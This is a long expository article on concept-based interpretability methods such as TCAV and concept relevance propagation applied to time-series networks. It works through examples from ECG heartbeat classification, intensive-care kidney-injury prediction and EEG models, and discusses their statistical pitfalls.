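# Concept-based explanations of hidden layers in time-series networks, and the limits set by the features beneath them

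## Time-series networks, their hidden layers and two kinds of feature

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output by linking its internal activity to patterns that a person can name or recognise. The best-known examples come from image classifiers, where the pattern might be stripes and the output "zebra". Researchers have since applied the same methods to networks that classify time series, which are sequences of measurements in time order, such as heartbeats, brain recordings, hospital records and machine vibrations. In both fields, the explanation has the form "the network gave this answer partly because it uses concept C".

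The statement "the network uses C" explains something only if the person who receives it can tell what C is. Inside the network, C is a list of numbers. To find out what the numbers stand for, someone has to look at examples that contain the pattern, or at pieces of input that activate the right unit, and be able to read them. Stripes in a crop from a photograph of a zebra are easy to read. Even an engineer may be unable to read a 0.4-second stretch of vibration from a gearbox, and would then learn only that the network uses some unidentified pattern.

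Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe interpretation using two vector spaces. The state of a model lies in a space Eₘ, whose axes are things like pixel values and the outputs of internal units. People think in a different space, Eₕ, whose axes are concepts, and nobody can list them all. An interpretation of the model is a function g from Eₘ to Eₕ. Kim and colleagues expect any such function to be imperfect, because it may miss parts of the model's state and will never cover every human concept. They place input values alongside internal values in Eₘ, the space people find hard to read. This is often about right for time series but less so for photographs, because people take in thousands of pixels without effort.

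### One heartbeat, 150 numbers

A time-series classifier takes a sequence and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) defines a univariate series as an ordered set of T real values, and a multivariate series as M such series in parallel. Each of these parallel series is an input channel, such as the readings from one sensor on a machine or one lead (one electrical view of the heart) in an electrocardiogram (ECG).

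Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trained an ECG network small enough to follow step by step. Its input is one heartbeat on one lead, taken from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database. The database covers 47 people, and at least two cardiologists annotated every beat. Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, had already split the long recordings into single beats. They resampled the signal to 125 measurements a second, scaled each ten-second window to lie between zero and one, and located the tall spikes called R-peaks. Starting from each spike, they cut out a piece 1.2 times as long as the typical gap between spikes in that window, and they padded shorter pieces with zeros. The network of Achtibat and colleagues receives 150 numbers, covering 1.2 seconds.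 It returns five scores: one for normal and similar beats, one for premature beats that start above the ventricles, one for beats that start in the ventricles, one for fusions of normal and ventricular beats, and one for paced or unclassifiable beats.

The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. The first one here applies 64 filters, each a list of seven weights set by training. At every position along the beat, the layer multiplies seven neighbouring measurements by the seven weights, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. For example, a shorter filter with weights −1, 2, −1 and no constant turns the measurements 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 into 0, 1.3, 0. This filter responds to a narrow peak and gives zero on a flat or steadily climbing stretch. Because the same weights apply at every position, the response to a peak does not depend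 on when the peak comes.

These outputs are activations, the numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given input. As one filter slides along the whole beat, its activations form a new time series that records how strongly one pattern is present at each point. This time series is a channel of the hidden layer, so "channel" can mean either a sensor at the input or a filter's output in a hidden layer. The first layer has one input channel and 64 output channels.

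A pooling step then keeps the largest of three neighbouring activations and moves two positions at a time, which roughly halves the length. The network repeats the filtering and pooling twice. A filter in the second layer spans all 64 channels of the first, so it has 7 × 64 = 448 weights and can respond to combinations, such as one first-layer pattern followed shortly by another. After the third round, the network averages over time and passes the result through two fully connected layers, of 64 and 32 units, to the five outputs. Its average accuracy on test beats was 89 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for a deeper network by Kachuee and colleagues.

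A hidden unit's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect it. For a convolutional network, which is built from sliding filters, *InceptionTime* (2019) gives the size of this field as 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1), where kᵢ is the filter length in layer i and every filter moves one step at a time. Three layers of length-7 filters would therefore have a receptive field of 19 measurements. In the heartbeat network, pooling widens the field because one step in the second layer covers two measurements and one step in the third covers four. The receptive fields of its three filter layers are 7, 21 and 49 measurements, or about 0.06, 0.17 and 0.39 seconds.

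The QRS complex, the sharp spike that the ventricles produce, lasts 0.08 to 0.12 seconds, according to *ECG-Based Heart Arrhythmia Diagnosis Through Attentional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). A first-layer unit covers roughly half of it, enough to respond to a slope or a level. A third-layer unit covers the whole complex and a good deal of the signal around it. The receptive field limits how much of the signal a unit can respond to, but nothing in the training makes the unit respond to a pattern that a cardiologist would have a word for.

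As Zhao, Shi and colleagues explain in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), recurrent networks process a series one time step at a time and carry along a hidden state, a list of numbers that they recompute from the current measurement and the previous state. Transformers compute the activations at each position as a weighted mix of all positions, with weights that depend on the data, so one layer can connect the start of a recording to its end. In either design a unit can depend on a very long stretch of signal, so its receptive field is little help in guessing what it responds to.

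Transformers have recently performed very well on time series. *TimEE* (Küken, Hoo and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes in the series as patches of 16 time points. On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the usual benchmark, it ranks first among the compared methods by ROC AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate the classes, and third by accuracy. Convolutional networks are still common. All the explanation experiments in *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) use InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier.

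### Time points and hidden units

Machine-learning papers use the word "feature" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion about concept explanations comes from sliding between them.

An input feature is one element of what the network receives. For a time series this is usually the value of one channel at one time point, and the heartbeat network has 150 of them. A hidden feature is something in a hidden layer that responds to a pattern. It can be a single unit, a filter together with the channel it produces, or a direction in the space of the layer's activations. If a layer has 64 channels, its activations at one moment are a point in a 64-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of channels, such as 0.6 times channel 3 minus 0.8 times channel 17, and the combination may follow a pattern that neither channel follows alone. *From Neural Activations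 to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) similarly divides concept methods into those that attach a concept to one unit or filter and those that attach it to a whole layer. It also describes work on image networks in which a combination of filters represented a concept better than a single filter did.

Input features and hidden features are hard to interpret for different reasons. The voltage 0.4 seconds into a heartbeat is a definite quantity, but it has almost no medical significance on its own. A channel in the third layer may well follow something a cardiologist cares about, but it has no label. Achtibat and colleagues describe one such channel, number 41, as responding to a "low, rising signal", a description they reached by looking at stretches of ECG. Interpreting a hidden feature therefore depends on being able to read the input. This supports the objection Vielhaben, Lapuschkin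 and colleagues (2023) raised in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* that a concept explanation is limited by how readable the features beneath it are.

Single time points sometimes carry meaning. If every series in a dataset has been cut and aligned so that the telling pattern always falls in the same place, time point 40 has a fixed role, like a column in a table. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and found that in much of the archive "time steps become features". They cite an earlier experiment that shuffled the time points of every series in the same way, which destroys the order but still gives each original time point the same position in every series. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 datasets. Swelam and colleagues count only 38 of the 128 datasets as real tasks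 on data sampled over time. An explanation in terms of time points could therefore look more sensible on this benchmark than on a continuous recording. The heartbeat data fall somewhere in between, because cutting one piece per R-peak partly aligns them.

### Where, but not what

The most common way to explain a single prediction is an attribution map, which assigns every input feature a number for its importance to the output. People usually display these numbers as colours on the photograph or trace. The simplest method in the survey by Zhao and colleagues uses the gradient. It measures the importance of the value xₜ at time t as |∂f/∂xₜ|, the absolute rate at which the class score f changes with xₜ. A common variant multiplies the gradient by xₜ. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divide the score among the input features.

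All of these maps show which parts of an input mattered, but not what about those parts mattered. Achtibat and colleagues show one for a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marks the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. Still, a person looking at the map recognises an eye and a stripe, and can form a guess about them.

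Such a map is less helpful for a heartbeat than for an image. Menadjiev and colleagues imagine one that singles out sample 137. A cardiologist instead reads the ECG wave by wave, from the P wave, in which the atria activate, to the QRS complex and then the T wave, in which the ventricles recover. They judge an enlarged left ventricle chiefly by the voltage of the QRS complex. In the example heartbeat that Menadjiev and colleagues use, two samples in different waves have exactly the same amplitude, so the value at a time point does not identify its wave. If the colours cover the whole QRS complex, the cardiologist knows where to look. But the map does not show whether the network responded to the height, width or slope of the spike, just as a map of the woodpecker does not show whether the network responded to the colour of its stripe.

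For other signals, even knowing which time points were relevant is not useful. Vielhaben and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a single sinusoid, a smooth regular wave, by its frequency. The classes might be five and eight cycles per window, with every peak the same height. If one peak is removed, the rest still reveal the frequency, and if the whole wave is shifted slightly, every peak moves but the class stays the same. Because no single peak determines the class, a faithful attribution map has to spread over the entire signal, and it shows only that the signal was important. Similarly, when Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect mixtures of such waves, the relevance was spread fairly evenly over all time points.

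### The same signal as a list of oscillations

The frequency domain is another description of the same data. It gives the strength of each oscillation (one cycle per window, two cycles per window, and so on) instead of the value at each moment.

The eight measurements 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 go through two full cycles. Multiplying them, value by value, by a two-cycle wave that starts at its peak and adding up the products gives the strength of the two-cycle oscillation, which is 4. With a wave of one, three or four cycles, the sum is 0. Delaying the signal by one measurement gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, which changes all eight values and the phase, the record of when the cycles begin. The strength at two cycles is still 4, provided the comparison also includes waves that start at zero, as the full calculation does. A reader told that a network relies on the two-cycle oscillation has learned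 its rule, but a list of the measurements it relies on would not reveal that rule, and would change from the first, third, fifth and seventh to the second, fourth, sixth and eighth after the delay.

Some features are easier to recognise in time and others in frequency. Achtibat and colleagues note that physicians are used to the ECG trace and that the medical literature defines ECG markers on it, whereas the pitch of a voice is easier to pick out among frequencies. The review *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) argues that explanations in the time domain alone are often insufficient for audio, biomedical and sensor data, because the patterns that define a class can lie in time, in frequency or in both. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) shows that attributions for the same model can differ between the two domains.

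A change of domain makes the "where" of an explanation more useful, while concept methods address the "what". There are two kinds of concept method. In the first, a person supplies the concept, usually as a set of examples, and the method looks for a matching direction in a hidden layer and tests whether the class score depends on it. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) works this way, but the direction may not really follow the intended concept. The second kind, which includes concept relevance propagation (CRP), starts from the network's own units and displays data in which a given unit matters, and a person tries to recognise the pattern. The unit certainly belongs to the network, but people may not be able to interpret the stretches of signal displayed for it.

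## TCAV on a network that predicts kidney injury from patient records

Hospital records are an unusual kind of time series because every input has a name, such as blood creatinine level, vancomycin dose or heart rate. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to a network that reads such records hour by hour and predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They wrote that nobody had yet applied TCAV to structured data over time.

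### From examples to a direction

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV on photographs. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a control set of random photographs. In one experiment, thirty pictures per concept were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer l, written fₗ(x) for an input x. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

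Suppose the layer has two units whose activations average (1.6, 2.8) for striped photographs and (1.0, 2.0) for random ones. The difference between the averages is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Taking this difference is one way to compute a CAV, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend it when the direction has to be stable, because it needs far less computing time than training a classifier. They found that the different methods give very similar directions.

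If the classifier also works on new examples, the layer encodes the concept in some form. This doesn't show that the network uses the concept for its answer, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. For example, a layer can carry information about stripes that later layers discard.

### From a direction to a score

To answer the second question, TCAV measures how the class score reacts when the activation moves a little along the CAV. Let h be the part of the network after layer l, which turns activations into the score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of an input x as the directional derivative

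S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(fₗ(x) + εv) − h(fₗ(x))] / ε = ∇h(fₗ(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h has one entry per unit, which gives the rate at which the class score rises with that unit's activation. It usually differs from input to input. Here are five zebra photographs with invented gradients, and v = (0.6, 0.8) as before:

| Photograph | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 |
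| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 |
| 5 | (−0.3, −0.1) | −0.26 |

For example, the product for the second photograph is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. Three of the five products are positive, so the score is 0.6.

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of S. Photograph 1 counts as much as photograph 2, and the score would still be 0.6 if every gradient were a hundred times smaller. A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore means that the concept raises the class score for most inputs, possibly by a tiny amount each time.

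Counting signs also makes the score unstable. If a different batch of random photographs tilted the CAV by eleven degrees, to about (0.43, 0.90), the product for photograph 3 would go from −0.20 to +0.02 and the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. In their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped shrinking, which they attribute to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. They warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and advise averaging over several runs.

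Schnoor and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth function, so each input contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply it rises. An input with S near zero then counts as about one half. With α set to 5, the five photographs give 0.60 with the original CAV and 0.64 with the tilted one. In practice, α should depend on how noisy the CAV is.

An analyst could also put random photographs in both sets and still get a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one random set from another. The random CAVs' scores usually average close to 0.5 as well.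 In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

Nicolson and colleagues note that if nothing non-linear follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so a single CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could check which cue each one relied on. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw attribution maps of the same networks picked the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

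One medical test of TCAV used a network that graded eye damage from diabetes in retinal photographs. For mild cases, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network did often grade mild cases too high. Patient records, unlike photographs, have a time axis, so applying TCAV to them requires a few more decisions.

### Which hours belong to the concept

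A recurrent network recomputes its activations every hour, so a patient who stays for five days produces 120 activation vectors in each layer. Researchers must decide which of these vectors are examples of a concept such as infection. Mincu and colleagues choose a time window, from t_start to t_end, in which the concept appears, and a control group of patients in whom it does not. They build the CAV in one of three ways.

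- They take only the activation at t_end, on the assumption that the end point sums up what came before.
- They take the activations at many hours between t_start and t_end and treat each as a separate example.
- They subtract the activation at t_start from the one at t_end, on the assumption that the concept lies in the change.

To decide whether a layer encodes the concept, they compare the classifier's accuracy with that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels. This tests how well the two groups can be separated, whereas Kim and colleagues test the concept's effect on the output.

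They next ask when the concept is present in a given patient. Their measure, tCA, is the cosine of the angle between the activation aₜ and the CAV:

tCA = (aₜ / ‖aₜ‖) · v.

In practice they replaced aₜ with its change over a fixed lag, such as 24 hours. If the activations of the two-unit layer above moved from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.4), the change would be (0.3, 0.4), which points along the CAV, so tCA would be 1. A change in the opposite direction would give −1. tCA therefore stops being informative once a concept has been present, or absent, for longer than the lag.

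Conceptual sensitivity (CS) is the same directional derivative as before, which Mincu and colleagues compute at every hour. They report its average over patients or hours, so its size affects the result. But they take the gradient of the predicted probability p, and the sigmoid that produces p has slope p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so CS shrinks when the network is nearly certain. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the measures may be most useful at particular moments, such as when the predicted risk crosses the alert threshold.

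CS describes how the network's prediction would change if the activation moved toward the infection concept, so it can be high even for a patient who has no infection. A patient may also clearly have an infection that does not affect the prediction.

### Two planted concepts

Mincu and colleagues first built synthetic data so that they would know what the network relied on, which nobody knows for certain when a network is trained on real patients. They generated 10,000 series, each with 100 time points and ten features of random noise. Each of two concepts was tied to its own five features and its own label. If a series contained a concept, then from a random change point onwards a regular wave appeared in that concept's features and its label switched on. A three-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, learned to predict both labels with 95 percent accuracy.

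They built each CAV from 100 series, using a window of the 25 steps after the change point. CAVs built from all steps in the window classified held-out examples with 89 to 93 percent accuracy, depending on the concept and layer. End-point CAVs reached 85 to 95 percent. CAVs built from the difference between start and end did worst, at 70 to 76 percent, and three of the six were no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

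The other two measures gave the expected results. Averaged over series, tCA was negative before the change point and turned sharply positive at it. Sensitivities for the first label were clearly different from zero only for the first concept, and likewise for the second label and second concept.

The synthetic test shows that the method can tell two concepts apart when they share no features and each fully determines its own label. Clinical concepts rarely meet these conditions. Infection, drugs and failing kidneys often occur in the same patients, and the test did not include such overlap, although the published code can generate it.

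### Four clinical concepts

The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Mincu and colleagues excluded patients under 18, which left 47,296. They summarised each record hour by hour, with 70,770 features per hour. Of these, 32,170 are continuous, such as laboratory values, and 38,600 are yes-or-no features, some of which only record whether a measurement exists for that hour. Most entries are empty at any given time.

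A three-layer recurrent network predicted whether a kidney injury of any severity would occur within 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.798, so about 80 percent of the time it assigned a higher risk to an hour followed by kidney injury than to an hour not followed by one.

The concepts were defined with simple rules over the records. The table compares CAVs built from hours sampled across the last day before the end point. Chance accuracy is 50 percent. NSAIDs are painkillers, including naproxen, that can harm the kidneys.

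| Concept | Concept group | Control group | CAV accuracy in layers 1, 2, 3 | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Healthy kidneys, later a stage 2 injury | No kidney injury | 89%, 82%, 76% | Positive throughout |
| NSAIDs | NSAID, then kidney injury | Kidney injury with no NSAID before it | 80%, 66%, 60% | Small |
| Antibiotics | Antibiotic, then kidney injury | Kidney injury with no antibiotic before it | 61%, 65%, 63% | Some |
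| Sex | Women with kidney injury | Men with kidney injury | 49%, 50%, 51% | No usable CAV |

The kidney-injury concept is deliberately circular, because kidney injury is also what the network learned to predict. The network's layers should therefore encode the concept and its output should depend on it, and a method that missed this would be useless. TCAV passed this test, with positive sensitivity for all the patients and times examined. In one patient, tCA began to rise about 48 hours before the injury reached stage 2 on a three-stage clinical scale.

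Two of the methods for building CAVs also did poorly on this concept. When Mincu and colleagues applied the end-point CAV to all hours of new patients who developed kidney injury, it recognised only about 30 percent of them, and the CAV built from differences recognised about 40 percent. The researchers suspect that both CAVs had overfitted to the moment of injury. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because they counted every hour of such a patient's stay as an example of the concept, including hours when the kidneys were still healthy.

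For the NSAIDs, the meaning of the CAV depends mostly on the choice of control group. Everyone in both groups went on to develop kidney injury, so the injury cannot separate them. If the controls had been ordinary patients, a CAV labelled "NSAIDs" might have pointed from health to kidney injury. Kim and colleagues call a direction between two chosen groups a relative CAV, and use it for comparisons such as brown hair against black hair.

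The results were weak with this stricter comparison. On other patients, accuracy fell to roughly 55 to 65 percent. tCA rose slightly before the injury, but it reached similar values in controls who had not taken the drug. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity was small because the CAV may not represent NSAIDs properly, or because the drugs may have only a marginal influence on the network's predictions. The fall in accuracy from 80 percent in the first layer to 60 percent in the third fits the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter. Drug orders are among the inputs, so the first layer could easily carry them forward even if the later layers made little use of them. The data also don't show that the drug caused any of the injuries, because the rule only required that the drug came before the injury.

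Mincu and colleagues used antibiotics to stand in for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis, another known risk factor for kidney injury. These CAVs were significant but separated the groups only loosely, with 61 to 65 percent accuracy. In the patient whose record they show in detail, alignment with the concept rose close to the kidney injury and not when the antibiotics were given. They conclude that the CAV does not detect the drug entry. This pattern is what one would hope to see if the CAV follows the infection, but it could also come from a CAV that follows the patient's general decline, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

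Sex was not an input to the network, but Mincu and colleagues tested it as a concept because the network whose design they had borrowed performed worse on women. They tried three time windows in each of three layers, and all nine CAVs had accuracies near 50 percent. Their network performed similarly for both sexes, with an AUROC of 0.862 for women and 0.845 for men.

Mincu and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that the network ignores sex. The patients may have been too varied, or the window may have missed the hours in which the difference shows. A linear classifier can also miss information that no flat boundary separates. A significant CAV is evidence that a layer encodes something that differs between the groups, but a failed one may only reflect the analyst's choice of patients, window or classifier.

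### Seventy thousand readable inputs

Mincu and colleagues also ranked single inputs by importance with two attribution methods, one based on gradients and the other on occlusion, which removes one entry and measures how much the prediction changes. The two lists of fifteen inputs had little in common. Occlusion ranked a warming blanket first, followed by two entries about the supply of nitric oxide. The gradient method ranked Nephrocaps first, a vitamin product for people with kidney disease. Serum creatinine was on both lists, which is reassuring but not very informative, since doctors use creatinine to diagnose kidney injury.

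A doctor can read every item on these lists, but fifteen items are about 0.02 percent of the inputs, and it is hard to see what they add up to. On the web page for the TCAV code, Kim and colleagues say that one reason to use concepts is that numbers become harder to make sense of as people have to combine more of them. The concept "infection" groups antibiotics, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and much else under one word that doctors already use.

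Patient records contain many inputs that mean something individually, unlike the heartbeat network's few inputs, which mean little on their own. The objection of Vielhaben and colleagues therefore has less force for patient records than for ECGs. Mincu and colleagues could define a concept with a rule about drug orders and creatinine levels, without looking at any curves, and a clinician who doubts an example can check the patient's chart. For records like these, the concept adds a summary of inputs that people could already read.

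### Confounding and tuning

Even with readable inputs, a CAV may not represent the concept it is named after, because the classifier will use any difference between the concept group and the control group. To limit this, Mincu and colleagues gave both groups the same number of patients and matched them on age, gender, length of stay, time until the injury and death in hospital. Matching controls only for the variables chosen. For instance, if patients on NSAIDs had more often come from surgery, a CAV labeled "NSAIDs" could represent surgery and still pass the significance test. Mincu and colleagues warn that their approach can miss confounders, and Nicolson and colleagues later showed on images that one CAV can mix several concepts.

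They also warn that a user might keep adjusting the CAV until the concept appears. The user can change the window, the building method, the layer, the control group and the lag. For kidney injury alone, they report four versions in three layers, or twelve CAVs. If a concept were absent and twelve independent tests each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent. CAVs from the same patients are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but an analyst who reports only the version that worked gives very little evidence that the concept is present. They set a good example by reporting their failed attempts with the concept of sex.

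Even an honestly built set of CAVs can leave out the concept that matters most. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that TCAV shows whether a concept is related to a prediction, not whether the chosen concepts account for it. They describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy survives if only the concept scores are available:

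completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

Completeness is 0.5 if the network is right 90 percent of the time, the best predictor from the concept scores is right 70 percent of the time, and chance is 50 percent. Completeness can also drop sharply when one concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that reports whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Completeness is 1 when every input is a concept, but it falls to 0 if one is left out, because the missing input then decides the answer.

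Mincu and colleagues mention this kind of measure as a possible safeguard, but they doubt that doctors need a complete set of concepts. A short list that someone can act on, such as dehydration or harm from a drug, might serve them better. Concepts can also come from the network itself. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports learned features for acute kidney injury in a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III. Mincu and colleagues chose their concepts by hand and had a clinician assess the results. They left open whether such explanations would change what doctors do or help patients.

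## TCAV on heart, brain and machine-vibration signals

Mincu and colleagues could define the concept "NSAIDs" by searching patient records for drug names. An ECG or a vibration recording contains only measurements, so researchers who want to test a concept on it must first obtain stretches of signal that show the concept. They have done this by measuring the curve, reusing experts' labels and simulating signals.

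### Diagnostic rules from cardiology

Cardiologists define many of their rules by widths and heights on the ECG trace. A QRS complex of at least 0.12 seconds, for example, is the main sign of complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that delays the left ventricle. The Sokolow-Lyon index adds the height of the R wave in lead V5 to the depth of the S wave in lead V1, and a sum above 3.5 millivolts suggests an enlarged left ventricle.

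In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) turned such rules into concepts using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 twelve-lead ECGs. A commercial program had already measured the waves, so the researchers could sort the recordings by rule automatically. For each of three diseases, they kept the rule that agreed best with the diagnoses in the dataset. They also added age over 75 and female sex as concepts. They tested two convolutional networks that choose among 23 diagnostic labels from 2.5 seconds of signal: LeNet, with three filter layers, and the much deeper XResNet. The two perform about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93.

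Wagner and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and built ten CAVs per copy, with new control ECGs each time. This gave 100 TCAV scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They interpreted a layer only if the linear classifier behind the CAV was more than 70 percent accurate. They called a result consistent if the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25 and did not include 0.5.

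The table gives the consistent effects across six layers of each network.

| Concept | Definition | LeNet | XResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | At least 0.12 seconds | Raises bundle branch block, lowers "normal" | Same |
| Sokolow-Lyon index | Above 3.5 millivolts | Raises enlarged left ventricle | Same |
| Abnormal Q waves | Any of three criteria for an old heart attack | Raises heart attack at the front and underside of the heart, lowers "normal" | Same |
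| Age over 75 | Patient data | In one layer, lowers "normal" and raises enlarged ventricle and both heart attack labels | In two layers, raises all the diseases |
| Female sex | Patient data | Raises "normal" and front heart attack, lowers underside heart attack and enlarged ventricle | Raises "normal" and, to some extent, bundle branch block |

The three disease rules passed in nearly every layer of both networks. The Sokolow-Lyon index did not consistently lower the score for "normal", which makes sense because many healthy people exceed its threshold.

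Bundle branch block shows what a concept can add to an attribution map. When Wagner and colleagues averaged such maps over many patients, the attribution fell mostly on the R-peak in lead V1, and they found it hard to tell whether the width of the QRS complex mattered. The TCAV result is about width by definition. A reader has to know what a QRS complex is and why a wide one is bad, but doesn't have to interpret a highlighted piece of signal.

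The CAV may still represent bundle branch block as a whole, including signs other than a wide complex. Wagner and colleagues chose the rule because it agrees well with the diagnosis, so the concept group contains many patients with the disease, and the controls were random ECGs without a wide complex. A stricter test of the Sokolow-Lyon index, for example, would compare only patients with an enlarged ventricle, some above the index's threshold and some below it, much as Mincu and colleagues compared only patients with kidney injury.

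The effect of sex on the model's predictions of anterior heart attacks is consistent with a problem in the labels. Wagner and colleagues grouped the attribution maps for one type of anterior heart attack and found a group of milder cases with a high share of women. They examined ten of these women's ECGs and concluded that doctors would now consider them normal variants, although the diagnostic standards used for the dataset counted them as heart attacks. TCAV alone would not have revealed this, because a positive score for "female" could have many causes.

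More recently, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, applied TCAV to a medical device, a network that detects a weakly pumping heart. The network reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 681 patients. They took nine concepts, such as atrial fibrillation and abnormal T waves, from diagnostic labels in another ECG collection and probed all four of the network's main blocks. Left bundle branch block had a score of 0.984 in the first of these blocks. All nine concepts are known warning signs for heart failure, so high scores for all of them might partly reflect one general direction from healthy to diseased ECGs. Comparing the concepts with each other could have checked this.

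### Events, rhythms and regions in the brain

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Specialists name some of its events, such as the sharp spikes that occur in epilepsy, and its frequency bands, which from slowest to fastest are delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma. Both the events and the bands can serve as concepts.

In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) used BENDR, a network with a convolutional stage followed by a transformer, trained on a large collection of unlabelled hospital recordings. They replaced the transformer with a small classifier, so despite the paper's title they explained a convolutional network. They probed five stages, from the encoder to the final classifier.

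One version of the network detected seizures in 60-second windows, with a balanced accuracy of 73 percent. Its concepts came from events that annotators had marked in other recordings. Two kinds of repeating epileptic discharge, one confined to certain areas and one spread over most of the brain, had significantly positive scores in nearly all five stages. Spikes followed by slow waves had significant scores only in the encoder. An epilepsy specialist would expect all three patterns to count as evidence of a seizure. The first two are long-lasting, while a spike is brief.

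This difference matters because each concept example was also 60 seconds long. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues point out in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* that an EEG event is often short, so a 60-second window may contain several kinds of event. A window labelled "spike" could contain mostly something else.

The second version of Madsen and colleagues' network distinguished left-fist from right-fist movements, real or imagined, in four-second windows, with a balanced accuracy of 83 percent. For this task they built concepts like "alpha activity in the right motor cortex", which no annotator had marked. They started with about 70 hours of EEG from people at rest and cut it into four-second windows. A standard algorithm then estimated how much of the electrical power came from each of 23 areas in each half of the brain. Some areas are always stronger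 than others, or lie closer to the scalp, so the researchers measured how unusual the power P in an area was for that recording:

|P − mean| / standard deviation.

Suppose the alpha power in one area is 8, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 3 standard deviations above its mean. In another area it is 20, with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores 1. The window becomes an example of alpha activity in the first area, even though the second has more alpha power.

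The right half of the brain controls the left hand. Consistent with this, the concept for the right motor and somatosensory cortex had a significantly positive score for left-fist movements in all five stages, while the score for the same area on the left was negative or not significant. The primary visual cortex, used as a kind of control, was not significant anywhere, but two other visual areas were significant in the final stage. Madsen and colleagues mention that participants moved in response to a visual cue, but say that explaining this result would take further experiments.

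The formula for this concept uses the absolute difference, so a window counts as an example whether its alpha power was unusually high or unusually low. The positive score therefore links left-fist movements to unusual alpha power on the right side, but does not show whether the network responds to a rise or a fall. A reader who knows only that "alpha activity" had a positive score would probably assume a rise, although alpha activity normally falls when a brain area becomes active.

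The fist recordings also come from a different dataset than the control windows, so a classifier could separate the two by equipment instead of movement. Madsen and colleagues used left-fist and right-fist recordings as concepts to check the method. For left-fist movements, the left-fist concept had positive scores and the right-fist concept had negative ones. Both concepts came from the same dataset, so equipment alone cannot explain the opposite signs.

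### Artificial brain waves

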